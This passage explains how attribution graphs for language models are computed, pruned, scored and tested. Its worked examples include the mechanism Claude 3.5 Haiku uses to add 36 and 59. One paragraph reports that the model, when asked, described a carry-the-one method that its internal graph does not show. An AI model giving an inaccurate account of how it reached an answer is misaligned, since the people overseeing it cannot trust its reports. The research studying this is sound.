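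The only nonlinearities left are inside the features. Everything between features is adding, copying or multiplying by fixed numbers. Ameisen and colleagues compare this to approximating a curve near one point, where the approximation matches the curve at that point but may differ from it farther away. The links are exact in that they add up perfectly for the local replacement model.

### Sending a feature's encoder vector backwards

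The *preactivation* $h_t$ of a target feature $t$, its value before the threshold applies, is the dot product of the feature's encoder vector $e_t$ with the residual stream at the feature's layer and position. In the local replacement model, that residual stream is a sum of contributions from token embeddings, earlier features and error vectors, each carried there by fixed linear steps. So $h_t$ is also a sum, with one term for each source.

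It would be slow to follow each source forward to every target. The software instead places $e_t$ at the target's input and runs a backward pass through the frozen model. At each earlier layer and position, this yields a vector $g$, which records how much $h_t$ would rise per unit added to each entry of the residual stream there. The link from any source is then a dot product. For a source feature $s$, the formula is the earlier one for two transcoder features at the same position, with $g$ in place of $e_t$:

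$$A_{s\to t} = a_s\,w_{s\to t}, \qquad w_{s\to t} = d_s\cdot g$$

The number $w_{s\to t}$ is called a *virtual weight* because it behaves like a weight between two neurons, although no single weight in the network has that value. With a cross-layer transcoder, $s$ writes to several layers, so its virtual weight is the sum of such dot products over the layers from its own up to the one just before the target's. A token embedding or an error has no activation to multiply by, so its edge is its vector's dot product with $g$.

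$e_t$ can travel back through a layer along the residual stream, which leaves it unchanged apart from the normalisation constants. It can also travel through an attention head, which moves it to each position the head took information from and multiplies it by the attention weight and by the matrix that determines what the head copies. The vector $g$ is the sum of the results from all possible routes. Suppose a source is at an earlier token than its target and only one head connects them. If the head's attention weight is 0.6 and the product of the decoder, copying matrix and encoder is 1.5, the virtual weight is 0.6 × 1.5 = 0.9.

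Ameisen and colleagues found links of this kind when they traced how their 18-layer model completes an acronym. Given "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", the model adds "DAG". At words such as "Digital", features for the word have edges to features at the end of the prompt that promote its first letter. Attention heads carry the information between these positions.

The software applies a stop-gradient to the features' outputs, so the backward pass doesn't go through any other features. An edge therefore measures only the *direct* effect of one node on another. If $s$ also affects $t$ through a third feature, that influence appears as a path of two edges.

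The same calculation works for an output token, starting from the token's row of the final matrix instead of an encoder vector. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, first subtract the average of all the rows from this row. Raising every token's score equally does not change the probabilities, so only a token's score relative to the average needs explaining.

Dunefsky and colleagues introduced most of this method in 2024, including the fixed attention patterns and normalisation. Their search started from one feature, kept the few strongest contributions at each step back, and then merged the resulting paths into a graph with attention heads as nodes. Ameisen and colleagues instead compute all of a target's incoming edges together. They also fold the heads into the edges, which simplifies the graph but hides which head carried a given link.

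### Why the incoming edges add up

Since the edges into $t$ are simply the terms of the sum that makes up its preactivation,

$$h_t = \sum_s A_{s\to t}$$

where $s$ runs over embeddings, features and errors at earlier layers and at the same or earlier positions. (Ameisen and colleagues' printed formula has $w$ where $A$ belongs, apparently by mistake.) If a transcoder has bias terms, they add a constant that depends on no source, and the edges sum to the preactivation minus that constant. For an active feature with a ReLU or JumpReLU, the preactivation equals the activation, so the edges account for the feature's whole strength.

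An inactive feature's activation is 0, so there is nothing to divide among its sources. But its preactivation might be −0.7, and decomposing that value gives edges that show which sources kept the feature off. *DifFRACT* (2026), which applies circuit tracing to image generators known as diffusion models, decomposes the preactivation for this reason.

Here is a small invented graph with no biases. $E_1$ and $E_2$ are the embeddings of two tokens, $F_1$, $F_2$ and $F_3$ are features, $R$ is an error node and $L$ is the logit of the output token.

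| Target | Incoming edges | Sum | Value of the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| $F_1$ | 2.0 from $E_1$ | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| $F_2$ | −0.5 from $E_1$, 1.5 from $E_2$ | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| $F_3$ | 1.8 from $F_1$, −0.4 from $F_2$, 0.6 from $R$ | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| $L$ | 3.0 from $F_3$, 0.5 from $F_1$, 0.5 from $R$ | 4.0 | 4.0 |

All four sums match. In a real graph, a mismatch that remains after accounting for biases means the code has a bug, such as an unfrozen nonlinearity.

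Reading back from $L$, most of the logit comes from $F_3$, most of $F_3$ comes from $F_1$, and $F_1$ comes entirely from the first token. To find how much each starting point contributes in total, one needs the virtual weights, which are the edges divided by the activations of their sources. They are 0.9 from $F_1$ to $F_3$, −0.4 from $F_2$ to $F_3$, 1.5 from $F_3$ to $L$ and 0.25 from $F_1$ to $L$. Each path contributes its first edge multiplied by the virtual weights along the rest of the path:

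| Path | Calculation | Contribution to $L$ |
|---|---|---|
| $E_1 \to F_1 \to F_3 \to L$ | 2.0 × 0.9 × 1.5 | 2.7 |
| $E_1 \to F_1 \to L$ | 2.0 × 0.25 | 0.5 |
| $E_1 \to F_2 \to F_3 \to L$ | −0.5 × −0.4 × 1.5 | 0.3 |
| $E_2 \to F_2 \to F_3 \to L$ | 1.5 × −0.4 × 1.5 | −0.9 |
| $R \to F_3 \to L$ | 0.6 × 1.5 | 0.9 |
| $R \to L$ | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The first token contributes 3.5, the second −0.9 and the error 1.4, which add up to 4.0 again. The second token lowers the logit even though its only outgoing edge is positive, because it strengthens a feature that works against $F_3$. The trace stops at the error node, which contributes 35% of the logit.

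$F_1$ affects the logit by a direct edge worth 0.5 and by a path through $F_3$ worth 2.7. Hanna and Ameisen separated direct from indirect effects in the open model Qwen3 14B. They gave it an example sentence about biologists followed by "Someone who handles financial records is", and it continued with "an". The graph contained features for "accountant", the word that would follow "an". These features might have raised the score of "an" directly or through other features that promote "a" or "an". To test this across their set of such sentences, Hanna and Ameisen changed the features for the planned word while holding all other features fixed, which left only the direct route. The effects were much weaker than when the other features could respond, so the indirect route matters.

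### The cost of a graph, and where to start

Each target requires one backward pass, so the worked graph requires four. With about a hundred active features per token, a 20-token prompt has about 2,000 targets and roughly a million possible edges. The amount of computation grows in proportion to the number of active features, and nearly all of it is in the backward passes through the underlying model.

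For longer prompts, Ameisen and colleagues compute the incoming edges of only a set number of features. They start with the edges into the output tokens and queue the features those edges come from by influence, meaning each feature's share of the effect on the output over all paths found so far. They then compute the edges into the features at the front of the queue, update the ranking, and repeat until they reach the set number.

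In the worked graph, expanding $L$ gives 3.0 for $F_3$ and 0.5 for $F_1$, so $F_3$ is expanded next. This adds $F_2$ to the graph, along with the path from $F_1$ through $F_3$, which raises the known contribution of $F_1$ from 0.5 to 3.2. $F_1$ is expanded third. If the budget ran out at this point, $F_2$ would stay in the graph without any causes, much like an error node, and the second token would be missing, although it lowers the logit by 0.9.

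In practice, the budgets are large enough that these omissions are probably minor for short prompts. Hanna and Ameisen expanded up to 7,500 features, starting from the most likely next tokens, with enough tokens to cover 95% of the probability, up to a maximum of ten. Computing a graph took seconds for the smallest Qwen3 model, which has 0.6 billion parameters, and a minute or two for the 14-billion-parameter model. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) kept 4,096 features per prompt before pruning the graph.

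### Relevance propagation

Freezing nonlinearities also works without a transcoder. *Layer-wise relevance propagation*, which predates language models of this kind, distributes an output score backwards through a network by rules that keep the total constant from layer to layer. *RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) uses these rules in place of ordinary gradients in attribution patching.

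Two of the rules are already familiar and treat attention patterns and normalisation divisors as constants. Another rule handles the nonlinearity inside MLP neurons. Many current models use SiLU, a function that multiplies its input $x$ by a number between 0 and 1 that depends on $x$. For $x = 2$, that number is about 0.88 and the output is 1.76. Multiplying the gradient by the input gives 2.18, which is more than the neuron's output. The relevance rule treats 0.88 as a constant, so the credit is 2 × 0.88 = 1.76, which equals the output.

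The last rule applies where a model multiplies two quantities it has computed, as the MLP layers of many newer models do. If the quantities are 3 and 4, their product is 12, but gradient times input credits each with 12. The rule halves each credit to 6.

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues checked attribution patching and RelP against real patching on 100 pairs of prompts of the Mary-and-John type. For the MLP outputs of GPT-2 Large, attribution patching's estimates had a correlation of 0.006 with the true effects, which made them useless, while RelP's had a correlation of 0.956. The improvement was smaller for attention outputs. Marks and colleagues found attribution patching mostly accurate, but they were estimating the effects of single SAE features rather than whole MLP outputs, so the results aren't directly comparable. Still, it would be unwise to assume that plain gradients work on a new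 model without checking some of the estimates by patching.

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues also ran the sparse feature circuits procedure on Pythia-70M with RelP in place of integrated gradients. The resulting circuits reproduced the model's behaviour about equally well, and RelP needed one backward pass where integrated gradients needed ten steps. However, someone has to choose suitable rules for each architecture. The rules also guarantee only that the credit adds up, not that it predicts what would happen if a feature changed, so the comparison with patching matters.

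Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, extended RelP to score edges, using the neurons of Llama 3.1 8B as nodes instead of dictionary features. They compared it with integrated gradients on the verb-agreement task by keeping only the strongest edges and measuring how much of the behaviour remained. RelP did best, preserving over 80% of the behaviour with around 100,000 edges, but only with stop-gradients on the MLP layers between the two neurons an edge connects. Without them, an edge includes indirect effects through other neurons, and the circuits were worse, probably because the same influence is counted on several edges.

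Arora and colleagues also convert every edge into units of the output, so that edges into different targets can be compared. They divide the edge by its target's activation and multiply by the target's contribution to the output. In the worked graph, the edge from $F_1$ to $F_3$ becomes 1.8 / 2.0 × 3.0 = 2.7, which equals the contribution of the path through $F_3$.

### Images and pairs of models

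*Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) extends the transcoder procedure beyond text to Gemma 3 4B, which accepts images as well as words, using per-layer transcoders trained for the purpose. Each edge is still the product of the source's decoder vector, the frozen model and the target's encoder vector. People still interpreted the graphs by hand to arrive at the final circuits.

*DifFRACT* needed more changes, because a diffusion model produces an image in many successive steps and has no next token to trace back from. Each of its graphs explains one feature, such as one for a cat's eyes, at one place in the image and at one step. Fully explaining an image would require a great many graphs.

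*Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) uses transcoders to compare two versions of a model, for example before and after training to reason. The transcoder, called an adapter here, learns only the difference between their MLP layers:

$$\text{MLP}_{base}(x) + T(x) \approx \text{MLP}_{target}(x)$$

Its features therefore describe what the extra training changed, and anything the two versions share stays in the original MLP. This makes the versions easier to compare, but it puts the MLP's neurons back between one feature and the next. The exact edge formula therefore covers only the paths that avoid those neurons, and any effect that passes through them has to be calculated with a gradient estimate or a relevance rule.

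## Cutting the graph down and testing what it says

Most edges in a full graph hardly affect the output, so researchers rank the nodes by influence, discard the weak ones and group the rest into a diagram a person can follow. They then test the diagram by changing features in the original network.

### Measuring influence

A feature with no edge to the output can still matter a great deal by acting through other features, so a measure of influence has to include indirect routes. Ameisen and colleagues first turn each edge into a share. They take its absolute value and divide by the total of the absolute values coming into the same target:

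$$A_{ts} = \frac{|A_{s\to t}|}{\sum_u |A_{u\to t}|}$$

Row $t$ of this matrix gives the share of node $t$'s input that comes from each node, and these shares add up to 1. Embeddings and errors have no input, so their rows are all zeros. In the worked graph from the last section, the edges into $F_3$ are 1.8 from $F_1$, −0.4 from $F_2$ and 0.6 from the error node $R$. Their absolute values add up to 2.8, so the shares are 0.64, 0.14 and 0.21.

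The strength of a path is the product of the shares along it. Multiplying the matrix by itself gives the total strength of all two-edge paths between each pair of nodes, the third power covers three-edge paths, and so on. The total over paths of every length is

$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \dots = (I-A)^{-1} - I$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. The sum comes to an end because edges only run from earlier layers to later ones, so no path can loop. A node's influence is its entry in the output token's row of $B$. If the graph has several output tokens, it is the average over their rows, weighted by each token's probability. (The published pseudocode multiplies $B$ by these weights from the wrong side, apparently by mistake. Copied literally, it would give every node an influence of zero.)

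In the worked graph, $F_1$ supplies 0.125 of the input to $L$ directly. It also supplies 0.64 of the input to $F_3$, which in turn supplies 0.75 of the input to $L$. Its influence is therefore 0.125 + 0.75 × 0.64 = 0.61. The same calculation for every node gives this ranking:

| Node | Influence | Running share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| $F_3$ | 0.75 | 30% |
| $E_1$ | 0.63 | 56% |
| $F_1$ | 0.61 | 81% |
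| $R$ | 0.29 | 92% |
| $F_2$ | 0.11 | 97% |
| $E_2$ | 0.08 | 100% |

The influences add up to more than 1 because every node on a path gets credit for the whole path.

### Pruning

To prune the graph, the software goes down the list and keeps nodes as long as the cumulative share stays within a threshold. A threshold of 90% keeps $F_3$, $E_1$ and $F_1$, along with the output. The remaining graph has a chain from the first token through $F_1$ and $F_3$ to $L$, plus the direct edge from $F_1$ to $L$.

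The pruned graph is easy to read, but it leaves out $F_2$, the only feature that inhibits the output, and the second token, which lowers the logit by 0.9, nearly a quarter of its final value. Someone who saw only this graph would have no reason to suspect that anything was lowering the logit. Taking absolute values at least lets a strong inhibiting feature survive pruning. Ameisen and colleagues mention setting negative edges to zero as an alternative, which would give $F_2$ no influence.

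A second step prunes the edges between the remaining nodes. Each edge's score is its share of the target's input multiplied by the target's influence, and the software keeps edges, starting with the highest-scoring, until they account for 98% of the total score. In the worked graph all four remaining edges survive. In real graphs this step removes far more than the first. With the default thresholds of 80% for nodes and 98% for edges, Ameisen and colleagues typically keep about a tenth of the nodes and a five-hundredth of the edges. They chose these thresholds by hand, as a compromise between keeping the important paths and getting a graph of manageable size.

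### Scoring the graph

The *replacement score* measures how much of the computation the graph accounts for. It is the share of the influence on the output that can be traced back to the prompt's tokens without passing through an error node. In the worked graph, the two embeddings contribute 0.63 + 0.08 = 0.71 of the influence, and the other 0.29 starts at $R$.

The *completeness score* penalizes errors less. For each node, it takes the share of the input that comes from features and embeddings rather than errors, then averages these shares, giving influential nodes more weight. In the worked graph, the share is 1 for $F_1$ and $F_2$, 0.79 for $F_3$ and 0.875 for $L$. The weighted average, with a weight of 1 for $L$, is 0.88. An error near the end of a long path lowers this score only slightly because the rest of the path still counts, while the replacement score excludes the whole path.

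After pruning, the dropped nodes count as errors. In the worked graph, the replacement score falls from 0.71 to 0.61 and the completeness score from 0.88 to 0.83. Completeness drops by only 0.05 even though pruning removed the second token, the error node and the only inhibiting feature, so a good score doesn't guarantee that the pruned graph has kept everything of interest.

Ameisen and colleagues show the trade-off on a real graph, for a prompt in which the 18-layer model completes the acronym of "The International Advanced Security Group":

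| Node threshold | Nodes left | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.9 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.8 (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.7 | 27 | 0.58 |

Cutting the graph from 236 nodes to 55 makes it much easier to read and lowers completeness by 0.17. Below 55 nodes, each node removed lowers completeness by more.

The scores can also be used to compare dictionaries. In an example with 10 million features of each type, a CLT had a replacement score of 0.61 and per-layer transcoders had 0.37, although their completeness scores were almost the same (0.80 and 0.78). The likely reason is that the CLT's paths are shorter, averaging 2.3 links against 3.7 in the earlier capital-city example. If about 80% of the input at each step comes from something other than an error, roughly $0.80^{2.3}$, or 60%, of the influence gets through 2.3 steps. For the per-layer transcoders, the figure is $0.78^{3.7}$,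 or 40%. These estimates are close to the measured scores, but they are rough because the path lengths and the scores come from different prompts. Over a wider set of prompts, switching to a CLT improved the scores more than any other change to the method, and adding features had diminishing returns.

Comparing scores across prompts of different lengths is risky. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) reports both scores for 300 conversations of two, four and six turns, using features that describe a whole turn. Both scores rose as the conversations got longer, and nobody has established why. Longer conversations may spread the computation over more feature nodes, which would raise the scores without improving the explanation.

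### Grouping features into supernodes

A pruned graph often still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges, and many of the nodes do nearly the same thing. When the 18-layer model completes the acronym for "The National Digital Analytics Group", three features are active on "Digital", each responding to the word in different cases and contexts. Only the word's initial D matters for this prompt, and all three features have positive edges to the same later features. Ameisen and colleagues therefore merge them into one *supernode*. To find features to merge, they look for ones that promote each other and push later nodes in the same direction.

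The edge from supernode $S$ to supernode $T$ is a weighted average over the features in $T$:

$$\text{edge}(S\to T) = \frac{\sum_{t\in T} f_t \sum_{s\in S} A_{ts}}{\sum_{t\in T} f_t}$$

Here $f_t$ is the fraction of feature $t$'s input that comes from outside $T$. Suppose $T$ has two features. The first takes all its input from outside $T$, half of it from $S$. The second takes 80% of its input from the first and 10% from $S$. A plain average of the two shares from $S$ would give the edge a weight of 0.30. The formula gives (1 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.1) / 1.2 = 0.43, because it gives less weight to a feature that gets most of its input from within the group.

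Grouping features into supernodes takes judgement. The "Michael Jordan" supernode in the basketball graph contains features for other celebrities and one that is more active on the word "synergy" than on Michael Jordan. The final diagrams also leave out necessary but dull parts of the graph, such as features for "this is a math problem", so Ameisen and colleagues don't score the diagrams. Readers therefore can't tell from a published diagram how much of the computation it covers.

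Birardi and Paulo (2025), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, examined a well-known hand-made graph on Neuronpedia that shows how Gemma 2 2B gets from Dallas to Austin. The graph has 21 features in five supernodes, with a completeness score of 0.70 and a replacement score of 0.30. This means that most of the input to its important nodes comes from nodes in the graph, but less than a third of the influence on "Austin" can be traced all the way back to the prompt.

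Making such a diagram by hand takes an experienced person about two hours per prompt. Ameisen and colleagues tried clustering features automatically, by their decoder vectors or their edges, but no method covered all the groupings they needed. Birardi and Paulo group features by behaviour instead. A language model writes four or five variations on the original prompt, the software records where each feature is most active in each one, and fixed rules assign the feature a role and a name.

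One feature in the Dallas graph shows why the variations help. On the original prompt, it is active on "is", so it could be detecting that word. On the other prompts, it is active on "is", "the" and "as", each time shortly before "capital", so the rules label it "say capital". For the Dallas prompt, this procedure sorted 458 of 1,182 features into eight supernodes, with a completeness of 0.83 and a replacement score of 0.53. Some of the improvement over the hand-made diagram must come from keeping over twenty times as many features.

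Features with similar descriptions may have different effects. In preliminary results from May 2026, Anthropic researchers asked a model for the color of grass and found two features that seemed to be about green. They were active on the same token, in similar layers, and promoted similar output words. Inhibiting one of them changed the answer from "Green" to "Red", while inhibiting the other had no effect. The second feature connected mainly to features for writing colors as hexadecimal codes. When the researchers asked for the hex value of green, inhibiting that feature changed the answer from the code for green to the code for blue.

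They then collected ten groups of similar-looking features, in each of which only one changed the output, and had the model Claude Opus 4.7 guess which. On a scale where 0 is perfect and random guessing averages 0.5, it scored 0.457 when it saw only the texts on which each feature was most active. When it also saw the output words each feature promotes and the feature's main downstream connections, it scored 0.355. Ten groups is a small sample, but the first result is a reason not to form supernodes from activating texts alone.

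### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

Addition is a good example for learning to read these graphs, because researchers can check the features' labels against every sum of two numbers below 100. For the prompt "calc: 36+59=", the graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku has two main routes to the answer.

One route estimates the size of the sum. Features for the approximate size of each number lead to a feature for adding something near 36 to something near 60, which leads to a feature for sums near 92. The other route works out the last digit. Features for numbers ending in 6 and in 9 lead to a feature for that pair of endings, which leads to features for sums ending in 5. The routes meet in features for sums ending in 95, and the model outputs 95.

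Ameisen and colleagues call the features in the middle of each route lookup table features, because they match a pair of inputs to a result, as a memorised addition table does. The model can't skip them. A feature's preactivation is a sum of its inputs, so before any lookup it consists of one term that depends on the first number and one that depends on the second. That implies

$$h(1,4) + h(2,3) = h(1,3) + h(2,4)$$

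where $h(a,b)$ is the preactivation on the problem $a+b$. If a feature is active on both 1+4 and 2+3, the left side is high, so at least one term on the right must be high too. The feature would then also be active on 1+3 or 2+4, whose sums aren't 5. A general "the sum is 5" feature therefore needs an intermediate step that recognises particular pairs.

If the graph is right, the two routes should be separable. To check, Ameisen and colleagues set the features of one supernode at a time to the negative of their normal values. Suppressing the last-digit features of either number also suppressed the lookup feature for 6 and 9 and the features for sums ending in 5 and 95, while the feature for sums near 92 stayed mostly intact. Suppressing the approximate-size features did the reverse. Without the lookup feature for 6 and 9, the model spread its answers over a range of about five numbers, as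 expected if it still had the approximate size but had lost the last digit.

Suppressing the features for a number ending in 6 made the model confidently answer 98, apparently because it kept the 9 in the tens place and added 9 to 9 for the last digit. By the same logic, suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 should give 92, since 6 plus 6 ends in 2, but the model answered 91. The graph correctly shows that the last digit depends on these features, but it doesn't explain which wrong digit appears, and the explanation for 98 may fit only by coincidence.

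*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* shows that the lookup feature for 6 and 9 is also active outside arithmetic problems. One example is a table of astronomical observations where a period starts at minute 6 and lasts about 39 minutes, so it ends at minute 45. Another is a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the publication year, 1995, is the volume number plus 1959, the year before the journal's first volume. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for two numbers ending in 9, the model's prediction changed from 1995 to 1998. This is stronger evidence for the feature's label than another arithmetic problem would be, because the text contains no plus sign and the last digit changed to 8, as it should when adding two numbers that end in 9.

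When asked how it got 95, Claude 3.5 Haiku answered that it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1 and then added the tens. This differs from the method shown in the graph for that conversation, which contained the same size and last-digit features as before.

### What an intervention can confirm

A CLT feature writes to many layers, which makes it harder to change in the original network. Adding the change at each layer as the model runs can count it twice. Suppose a feature writes to layers 2 and 3, and layer 3's output in the original network depends partly on layer 2's. Changing layer 2's output then already changes layer 3's, and the change made directly to layer 3 is added to that.

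In *constrained patching*, the researcher picks a range of layers. The software computes in advance what each MLP output in that range should be with the feature changed, and holds the outputs at those values. The network's MLPs after that range respond normally. Ameisen and colleagues also keep every attention pattern fixed, so these experiments can't show effects that depend on changes in attention patterns.

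Holding the outputs fixed guarantees that some predictions will succeed. Suppose a graph shows feature A exciting B, B exciting C, and C raising a word's score. If the patched range runs up to the layer where B reads the residual stream, A's effect on B has to match the graph, because it is just A's decoder vectors multiplied by B's encoder vector, through connections that the experiment has frozen. The changes in C and the word's score do test the graph, because they depend on how the original network's MLPs respond. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* treats effects on the model's actual output as the most important evidence for this reason.

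The worked graph can show what a prediction looks like. Setting $F_1$ to zero removes its edge of 1.8 to $F_3$, so the preactivation of $F_3$ falls from 2.0 to 0.2. What happens next depends on the threshold of $F_3$:

- If the threshold is 0.1, $F_3$ stays active at 0.2. It contributes 0.2 × 1.5 = 0.3 to the logit, the error node still contributes 0.5, and $L$ falls from 4.0 to 0.8.
- If the threshold is 0.5, $F_3$ switches off entirely and $L$ falls to 0.5.

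Subtracting the paths that start from $F_1$ (2.7 and 0.5) gives 0.8, so adding up paths predicts the result only if no feature crosses its threshold. Both figures are also predictions about the local replacement model. In the original network, $L$ might fall only to 2.5, perhaps because a previously inactive feature takes over from $F_1$. That would be evidence against the graph, while the drop in $F_3$ might have been certain from the start.

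The choice of range affects the result too. In the acronym example, the features for "Analytics" act mostly through later features for saying "A", "DA" and "DAG", which are in layer 13 and later. If the patched range includes those layers, the experiment holds their MLP outputs fixed and so blocks much of the effect it is meant to measure. As expected, the effect on the output shrinks as the range ends closer to the last layer. Ameisen and colleagues typically try several ranges and report the one with the largest effect, which makes the results look somewhat stronger than a range chosen in advance would.

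They also considered *iterative patching*, which recomputes the features inside the range layer by layer so that they can react to the change. This captures more of a feature's total effect. But the software has to encode and decode the activity repeatedly, errors accumulate, and it becomes harder to tell which edge the experiment has tested.

Setting a feature to zero often has too little effect to change the output, so researchers multiply its value by a negative factor instead. The supernode for saying "A" in the acronym contains a single feature, and suppressing it had only a minor effect on the output until the factor reached −5. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that their features capture only part of each mechanism, so they have to overcompensate for the part that keeps working. Their explanation is plausible, but a feature never reaches −5 times its normal value when the model runs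 undisturbed. Such an experiment is therefore better evidence that a connection exists than of how much it contributed to the original answer.

### How often the predictions hold

In the Dallas example from the first section, it was unclear whether the Texas features contribute to the answer "Austin". Inhibiting the Dallas features in Claude 3.5 Haiku weakened the Texas features but left the "say a capital" features largely unaffected, and the model named other state capitals. Inhibiting the "say a capital" features made it answer with something other than a capital. When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated the California features from a similar prompt about Oakland, the answer changed to "Sacramento". They had settled on their labels and supernodes before running any of these tests. The tests show that the model does use the Texas step, although the graph also shows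 a direct route from Dallas to Austin.

Case studies like this one are selected, so Ameisen and colleagues also ran broader tests on the 18-layer model. On 20 prompts, they ablated every feature and measured how much the output probabilities changed. A feature's influence predicted the size of the change best, followed by its direct edge to the output and then its activation. This supports using influence to decide what to prune.

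They then took pairs of features and compared the first feature's influence on the second in the graph with how the second changed when they ablated the first. The rank correlation was 0.72, where 1 would mean that the graph ranked all the pairs correctly. This is a good result, but the comparison ignores sign, so it doesn't test whether the graph correctly separates excitation from inhibition. Each ablation also covered the two layers after the feature's own, and direct effects on features within that range can't fail this test.

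The strictest test compared the whole local replacement model with the original network. Ameisen and colleagues made the same small change in both and compared the effects on later layers. One layer on, the two responses had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. The errors compounded over further layers. The direction of the response got gradually worse, while its size could become completely wrong, especially with the larger dictionaries. This may have occurred because the replacement model holds normalisation fixed, whereas the original network uses it to rescale vectors that have grown too long.

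These results suggest that short chains are more trustworthy than long ones. A graph's prediction of a feature's effect a few layers later has a fair chance of being right, but a precise prediction of an effect fifteen layers later does not. The case studies can still succeed because they usually involve changing many features at once and checking only whether the effect goes in the right direction.

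The graphs often reveal nothing worth testing. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* estimates that they gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts its researchers tried, and its case studies come from that quarter.

### Comparing graphs with simpler methods

An intervention that works might have worked with any set of strong features, so it needs a control. Birardi and Paulo tested their supernodes by trying to change the answer for one US state into the answer for another. They suppressed the features for the original city, state or capital, or some combination of these, and amplified the corresponding features for the target. For Gemma 2 2B and the 49 states other than Texas, with Austin as the target, the results were as follows:

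| How the features were chosen | Successful swaps |
|---|---|
| Automatic supernodes | 40 of 49 |
| Hand-made supernodes for the target | 38 of 49 |
| Highest influence in the graph, ignoring labels | 6 of 49 |
| Random features from the same layers | 0 of 49 |

The third row matters most because its features had at least as much influence on the output as the labelled ones, yet they still mostly failed. A researcher therefore has to know which important nodes belong together, as well as push hard on them. Birardi and Paulo also let the attention patterns respond freely, which removes the guarantee that frozen patterns give to some direct effects.

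However, the procedure gave each swap many chances. It counted a success if any combination of city, state and capital features worked, and after a miss it searched for a better strength. The random features were tested the same way, so the comparison is fair, but 40 out of 49 is not the success rate of a single prediction. Some combinations also included features for the target capital itself, and getting "Austin" by amplifying features for saying "Austin" reveals little about the steps before it.

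Over all 2,450 pairs of states, the labelled features succeeded in 72.8% of cases and random ones in 0.7%. Elsewhere, the success rate was 77.8% for the writers of books in which a character appears, 41.7% for the founders of companies that make a product, and 18.9% for the first names of painters.

*DifFRACT* makes a similar comparison in image generators, using a common failure in which a model prompted for "a white stop sign" draws a red one. In the graph for a feature that is active on red areas of the image, features for the words "stop sign" push towards red and outweigh the features for "white". Suppressing the red feature alone fixed only a minority of images, but suppressing it together with three features from the graph fixed 26 to 30 of 30 images for each of three prompts.

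Four features might do better than one however they were chosen, so the experimenters repeated the test on eight prompts with exactly four features each time. An annotator who didn't know how the features had been chosen judged the images. The requested color appeared in 82.1% of images when the companion features came from the graph, and in 76.7% when they were the features most often active together with the red one, which a researcher can find without a graph. That difference was not statistically significant. However, the graph's features destroyed the object in fewer images, 13.8% against 21.7%. The graph's advantage was larger on two other image generators, where an AI model judged the images. In this case the graph seems to be modestly better than a method that takes much less work.

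Another experiment in *DifFRACT* tested whether a graph can be used to predict that an intervention will have no effect. The graph for a cat feature contained another feature that is active on the word "dog" and has strong negative edges to cat features. Reversing this suppressor on prompts about dogs should not produce a cat, because other features still produce the dog. In 36 attempts, it never did. Removing the dog features alone produced one cat in 36 attempts. Doing both, with weaker changes to the dog features, produced a cat in 36.1% of images. If pruning had removed the inhibiting features, as it removed $F_2$ from the worked graph, this combination would not have been apparent from the graph.

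### Circuits made from SAE features

Marks and colleagues score a circuit $C$ by setting every node outside it to its average value and computing

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(C)-m(\emptyset)}{m(M)-m(\emptyset)}$$

where $m(M)$ is the full model's average score on the task, $m(C)$ is the score with only the circuit working normally, and $m(\emptyset)$ is the score with every node at its average. If these are 4, 3 and 0, the circuit accounts for 75% of the behaviour. The opposite test removes the circuit and leaves the rest of the model alone. Ideally nothing of the behaviour remains. (They call this test completeness, which has nothing to do with the completeness score of an attribution graph.)

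In Pythia-70M, the verb-agreement feature circuit of about 100 nodes did far better than neurons, about 1,500 of which were needed to account for even half of the behaviour. Removing a few nodes from the feature circuit eliminated the model's ability to do the task, while achieving the same result with neurons meant removing hundreds. The comparison slightly favours features, because an error node in a feature circuit can carry far more information than a single neuron.

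A more practical test is whether someone can use a circuit to fix a model. Marks and colleagues trained a classifier on top of Pythia-70M to tell professors from nurses by their biographies. In the training data, every professor was a man and every nurse was a woman, so the classifier could succeed by detecting gender, and it largely did. On a balanced set of biographies, its answers matched the person's profession 61.9% of the time and their gender 87.4% of the time.

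Their method, SHIFT, starts by finding the features that contribute to the classifier's answers, and here it found 67. A person inspected each one and judged whether it was relevant to the task, without seeing any further labelled biographies. Marks and colleagues then ablated the 55 that seemed irrelevant, such as those promoting words associated with women.

| | Profession correct | Matches gender | Worst group |
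|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| After SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| After SHIFT and retraining | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

The last column gives the classifier's accuracy on whichever of the four groups (male and female professors and nurses) it classified worst. After retraining on the original biased data, the classifier was about as good as one trained on balanced data from the start. Choosing 55 features by measuring their effect on gender predictions gave the same profession accuracy as choosing features by human judgement, so the labels were good enough for this purpose. The method didn't work with neurons, because almost none could be interpreted.

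SHIFT is probably the best evidence that SAE features are useful in a trace, but it only requires knowing which features matter and doesn't use the edges between them. An independent attempt to explain individual predictions of GPT-2 small used the same general approach with a simpler gradient estimate, and had much less success with the edges.

The experimenters took five short prompts and looked first at the feature with the largest effect on each prediction. This feature clearly matched the model's answer in only two cases. One was a feature for closing parentheses after "Copyright (C", and the other was a feature for "question" after "To be or not to be, that is the". After "Make America Great", for example, the model predicted "Again", but the top feature promoted a range of capitalised transition words.

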